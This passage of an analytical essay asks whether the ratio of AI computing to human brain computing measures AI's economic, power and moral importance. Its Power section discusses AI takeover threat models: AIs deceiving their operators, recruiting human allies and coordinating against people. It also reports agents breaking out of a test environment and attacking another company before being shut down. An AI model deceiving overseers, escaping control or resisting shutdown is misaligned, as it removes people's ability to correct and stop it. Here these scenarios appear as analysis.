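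Milkweed assumed that the cost of running AI would keep falling at least tenfold a year. On that basis, the share of knowledge workers that the available chips could replace would rise from 1 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2027. The forecast takes the rate at which the cost of old tasks fell and applies it to work that models couldn't yet do. Harder work also uses more tokens. The Conffab talk mentions agents that take 20 to 100 turns on one task, which can offset much of the saving.

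### A brain estimate inside an economic model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. It converts computing into labour with a simple division:

digital workers on a task = computing used on the task / computing needed to replace one worker

The computing needed to replace a worker depends on how hard the task is. For the easiest tasks, *GATE* uses 10^15 FLOP per worker per year, based on a program that reads printed characters. Recognising one character takes about a million operations, so reading 20 characters a second for a year takes 6 × 10^14 operations, which *GATE* rounds up. The hardest task requires nine orders of magnitude more computing than the easiest.

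The top of the scale comes from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. His central value of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and *GATE* raises this to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The hardest tasks therefore require about 30 times as much computing as Carlsmith's central value for a brain. Byrnes would lower Carlsmith's figure instead.

*GATE* starts with 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI in 2025. The next table shows how many digital workers this compute would support if all of it went to one kind of task and suitable software existed.

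| Difficulty of the task | FLOP per worker per year | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| Middle of the range | 3 × 10^19 | about 300 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 10,000 |

*GATE* allows its estimate of the requirement for the hardest tasks to be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the 10,000 could be anything from 100 to a million. This matters for growth because the model treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of labour on one task holds back the whole economy. Ten trillion digital workers reading printed characters can't make up for a lack of workers on the hardest tasks.

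Because computing grows quickly, even a large uncertainty in how much is required changes the timing by only a few years. *GATE*'s labour force is 3.6 billion people, and matching it with digital workers on the hardest tasks would take 360,000 times the initial computing. Suppose computing grows 2.5-fold a year and better software makes each operation 2.5 times as valuable every year, in line with estimates of past progress that *GATE* cites. Matching the labour force then takes seven years from the start of 2025. If the requirement is 100 times lower, it takes four and a half years, and if it is 100 times higher, it takes nine and a half.

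That simple calculation assumes that someone can train an AI to do the hardest tasks. *GATE* takes the training compute this requires from Cotra's work on biological anchors, with a central value of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. So estimates based on biology affect both when its digital workers can do the hardest jobs and how many of them there are. *GATE*'s results can't serve as an independent check on the digital-to-biological ratio, because an error in Carlsmith's figure would affect both the results and the ratio.

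## Whether the ratio shows how important AI is

Musk's advice to track the ratio has a sensible argument behind it. Computing is one of the main inputs to AI and is fairly easy to track through sales figures, while the number of people hardly changes. A rising ratio therefore means there is more hardware per person on which AI workers could one day run.

### Counting AI workers

More computing has made AI more capable, at least when developers use it to train a single model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote grammatical text that meant almost nothing, with GPT-4, which was released about four years later and could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much "effective" computing as GPT-2's, a measure that counts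 better algorithms as additional computing.

However, this is evidence about training runs, not the world's total computing capacity. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which all the AI chips sold by the end of 2022 could in theory have done in ten hours. The important factor was how much of the world's capacity one company could use for one model.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument from sheer numbers. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, points out that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could therefore use the same hardware to run a great many copies:

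copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

He assumes that this happens around 2036 and takes the other figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors. This gives several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies on the same chips.

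The brain estimate also affects the number of copies, because Cotra used it to work out what a human-level AI would need. If training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, the formula gives about 320 million copies. At 10^15 per second it gives 32 million, and at 10^17 only 320,000.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects something similar much sooner. He thinks that by about 2027 the hardware that trained a model will be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million such copies could do the work of 10 to 100 million people, except where they have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

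MacAskill and Moorhouse focus more on growth. They estimate that the computing available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They suppose AI research starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. The next table shows how long that workforce would take to match the world's roughly ten million human researchers, and then the whole human population.

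| Growth in AI research effort | Time to match 10 million researchers | Time to match 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year (recent trends) | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 5-fold a year (their conservative case) | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (more chips, no better software) | 5 years | 12 years |

The claim that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort is true of the yearly percentages (2,400 against 4). Measured by doubling time, the gap is smaller but still very large, since AI research effort would double every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. The comparison is also a little unfair to people, because it counts every gain in computing and software toward AI research effort but leaves out how the same gains give human researchers better tools each year.

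Chips contribute only the 2.5 in this calculation, or a bit over a quarter of the doublings. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade even if computing stops growing, provided AI can substitute for human researchers by then. Anyone convinced by their argument should probably watch software more closely than the ratio.

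To get from the ratio R to a number of AI workers takes two more quantities:

AI workers per person = R × s × e

The share of the world's chips doing a given job is s, and e is how efficiently the software uses them compared with a brain. If R is 0.01, a tenth of the chips do the job and the software is exactly as efficient as a brain, there is one AI worker for every thousand people. But e varies widely between jobs. It is about 5,000 for producing text, based on the operations that chips and brains use per token, and zero for a job that no AI can do. A rising R shows that the world could run more copies of whatever AI it has, but not how many useful workers those copies would amount to.

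### Is a ratio of one a threshold?

AI has already done a good deal even though digital computers don't yet do more computing than all human brains, which sounds like a point at which something should happen.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

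At the central brain value, the ratio was then about 0.01, meaning that human brains had about a hundred times the computing capacity of the chips. Yet people had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. Human expertise still mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI had released in October each came from a single prompt.

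One theorem, however famous, can't show that AI does more thinking than humanity. Perhaps the threshold applies to the total amount of work instead. A ratio of that kind has already passed 1 inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the time the company's AI agents spend running with the time its research staff spend working. The agents' total was lower before June 2026, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

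Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep pace with such figures. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents completed 35 per cent of such tasks unaided in October, up from 13 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is fast progress, but nothing in these figures suggests that June was a turning point.

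An older ratio compares the power humanity uses with the power all human bodies run on. It passed one long ago and is now about 24. The machines that use this power changed the world, but historians don't date the Industrial Revolution by the year the ratio reached one.

Someone who believes in the threshold can reasonably reply that the brain estimate may be too high. If a brain does 10^13 operations per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the ratio passed one around the autumn of 2026, and the Riemann proof arrived when they would have expected it.

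This reply is circular if the only reason for choosing 10^13 is that it makes the dates match. By the same method, someone impressed by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could date the crossing to that month. The brain would then have to do about 7 × 10^10 operations per second, which is less than one per neuron.

Byrnes gives several independent reasons to take a low figure for the brain seriously. But whether the right figure is 10^13 or something else, a ratio of one wouldn't show that AI has overtaken humanity. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the ratio takes about 18 months to go from 0.5 to 2, and it's hard to see why anything special should happen in the middle. AI Impacts made the same objection to Kurzweil's billionfold lead. A low figure would still matter, because it would mean that the world already has enough chips for billions of human-level AIs and lacks only suitable software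 and reasons to run it.

### Adding up minds

Adding up computing makes sense for work like answering letters, where two AIs can answer twice as many as one, but not for research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that one agent can be as good as one human, but that two agents are not as good as two humans. On a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, agents could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional effort. They then stopped making progress until they had a stronger model or better supporting software.

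One likely reason is that copies of the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose a single attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success. A hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), but if every copy fails for the same reason, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Real copies are somewhere in between, since the same model can try different approaches.

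Copies may also have an advantage over people. A reader of Grace's 2016 post suggested that digital minds could test new ways of coordinating and copy the best one to every member of the group, which no human organisation can do. If so, a million copies could be worth more than a million separate people for some jobs and far less for others, so no single total would be right for both kinds of job.

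The human total is no easier to interpret, because eight billion people use most of their brainpower to run their own lives and only a tiny part of it on any problem they share. The neuroscientist Dean Burnett, in *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (2025), calls it meaningless to say that an AI is "more powerful" than even a single brain, and notes that if power means watts, any working AI program already is. He goes too far, since a person and an AI system can take the same test, but there is no test that eight billion people take together.

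Software also greatly affects what the same hardware can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later its best model could complete 12-hour tasks. That is a 180-fold increase, while the world's stock of AI chips grew only about twelvefold over 2024 and 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a very rough estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood. If that is even close, better learning methods could matter more than several more years of chip sales.

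### What neuron counts predict

Biologists have had the same trouble with neurons. The idea that neurons are standard parts goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). If neurons were standard parts, the animal with the most neurons should be the most intelligent.

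In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, more than the elephant's 5.6 billion but fewer than the long-finned pilot whale's 37 billion. Ravens, with about 2 billion neurons in the whole brain, do as well as great apes on some tests of planning.

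Where neurons are and how they connect matter as much as how many there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even among human researchers, brain size varies only modestly, yet the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

Counts are a better guide to ability when the design stays roughly the same. Among primates, species with more neurons in the cortex tend to be better at solving problems, and training a larger version of the same AI model on more data usually improves it. So within one family of AI systems, growth in computing is decent evidence of growing ability. But the ratio compares chips with brains, and their designs differ much more than a raven's brain differs from an ape's.

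### Economic and social effects

Even a very capable AI changes the economy only as fast as people put it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves.

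One of their examples is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, whether a thousand or a billion AI researchers worked on it.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the six years as fixed. They ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay from the same group, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a technology that is normal in this sense can still change almost everything.

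MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that institutions matter and that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. They still think a large enough increase in research would produce an explosion of new technology. Much of the disagreement is over whether AI could do the slow steps in research itself, or make them unnecessary. More chips would speed up a slow calculation, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

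Bottlenecks appear even inside AI companies, where there are few regulators or reluctant customers to slow adoption. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and increasingly limit progress. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing use in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

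Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, because it is about as checkable as work can be. The rejected papers are weaker evidence about the future, since the next models may do better, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test.

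A high ratio therefore implies large economic effects only if software exists that can do valuable work and institutions find ways to use it. A low ratio doesn't rule out large effects, because even with R at 0.01, AI could transform an industry that needs only a small share of the chips.

### Power

The ratio could be the same whether thousands of organisations owned the chips or a single company did, but power would be distributed very differently.

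At the end of 2025 the real world was closer to the second, since five companies owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity. Meta alone owned about 2.3 million H100e, or 4.6 million brain-equivalents at the central value. That is 58 for each of the roughly 79,000 people it employed, while the world as a whole had one for every 205 people. Meta's figure per person is about 12,000 times the world's, but Meta isn't 12,000 times as powerful as an average group of the same size, and it uses many of the chips to choose posts and adverts. Still, the figure for one company is more informative about power than the world's ratio. Knowing who can decide what the chips do would be even more informative. That may be the owner, a company that rents them, or a government that can order either to stop.

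Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the number of copies could hide how concentrated power is. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best AIs. He counts this as about ten minds that would decide almost everything, because copies of the same model would share the same values. Karnofsky would count the same copies in millions. Both counts are reasonable, because a million copies can do a million jobs but amount to one faction if they all have the same goals.

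Karnofsky considers a case in which AI systems themselves take control, and writes that what matters then is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". This is the closest anyone comes to treating the ratio as a measure of power, but he explicitly assumes that the AIs have human-like skills and coordinate against people. If they didn't coordinate, he would have no reason to add them together. A larger total doesn't by itself give a group control, since ants have about seven times as many neurons as humanity.

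People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that AI systems might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or deceive the company that runs them about what they are doing. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack makes the assumption about coordination more plausible, and it happened when the ratio was about 0.01. But OpenAI was still able to shut down part of its training system and pause some training, so the agents were not nearly as safe from shutdown as those Karnofsky describes.

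An AI takeover may not require large numbers of copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, finds a takeover plausible but doesn't treat hundreds of millions of copies as critical to it. Karnofsky himself describes another route, in which a much more intelligent AI wins by inventing better weapons or manipulating people. If either is right, a low ratio doesn't protect against a takeover. Musk may be right to infer a loss of human control from a million times more silicon intelligence, but the inference depends almost entirely on premises about what AI systems want and whether they can cooperate.

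### Moral standing

If AI systems can have experiences that are good or bad for them, their number might matter morally. MacAskill and Moorhouse include digital minds among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. A simple use of the ratio would treat computing as a measure of welfare. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, the chips of autumn 2026 would then matter as much as 80 million people.

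The ratio measures AI's moral importance only if the programs on the chips are conscious, or can at least suffer or benefit in some way, and if the amount of welfare rises in proportion to the number of operations. If the first premise is false, the programs have no moral weight, however many chips run them. There is little evidence for the second even in animals. In a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver argued against using neuron counts alone to compare how much different animals' welfare matters. Many neurons have little to do with feeling, and there is no good evidence that having more of them makes pain more intense. By neuron count, an elephant's suffering would matter three times as much as a person's. Shriver would still let neuron counts contribute to an estimate, alongside evidence about behaviour and abilities.

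The number of operations on a chip is a worse measure of welfare than the number of neurons in an animal. Animals' nervous systems share an evolutionary history, which gives some reason to expect similar structures to have similar effects. A chip does the same kinds of multiplications whether it is forecasting the weather or running a program that might have feelings. If engineers rewrote that program to behave identically with half as many operations, few people would say its welfare had halved.

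It is also unclear how many minds to count. A million copies of one model might count as a million minds, one mind, or none. This choice could change the total far more than any error in the chip data.

Specialists take the first premise seriously. In 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed several dozen specialists about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030. These figures may be high, because people who choose to work on digital minds probably find them more plausible than most researchers do. Even if the figures are accurate, they concern only whether such minds will exist, and the inference from the amount of computing to the amount of welfare still fails.
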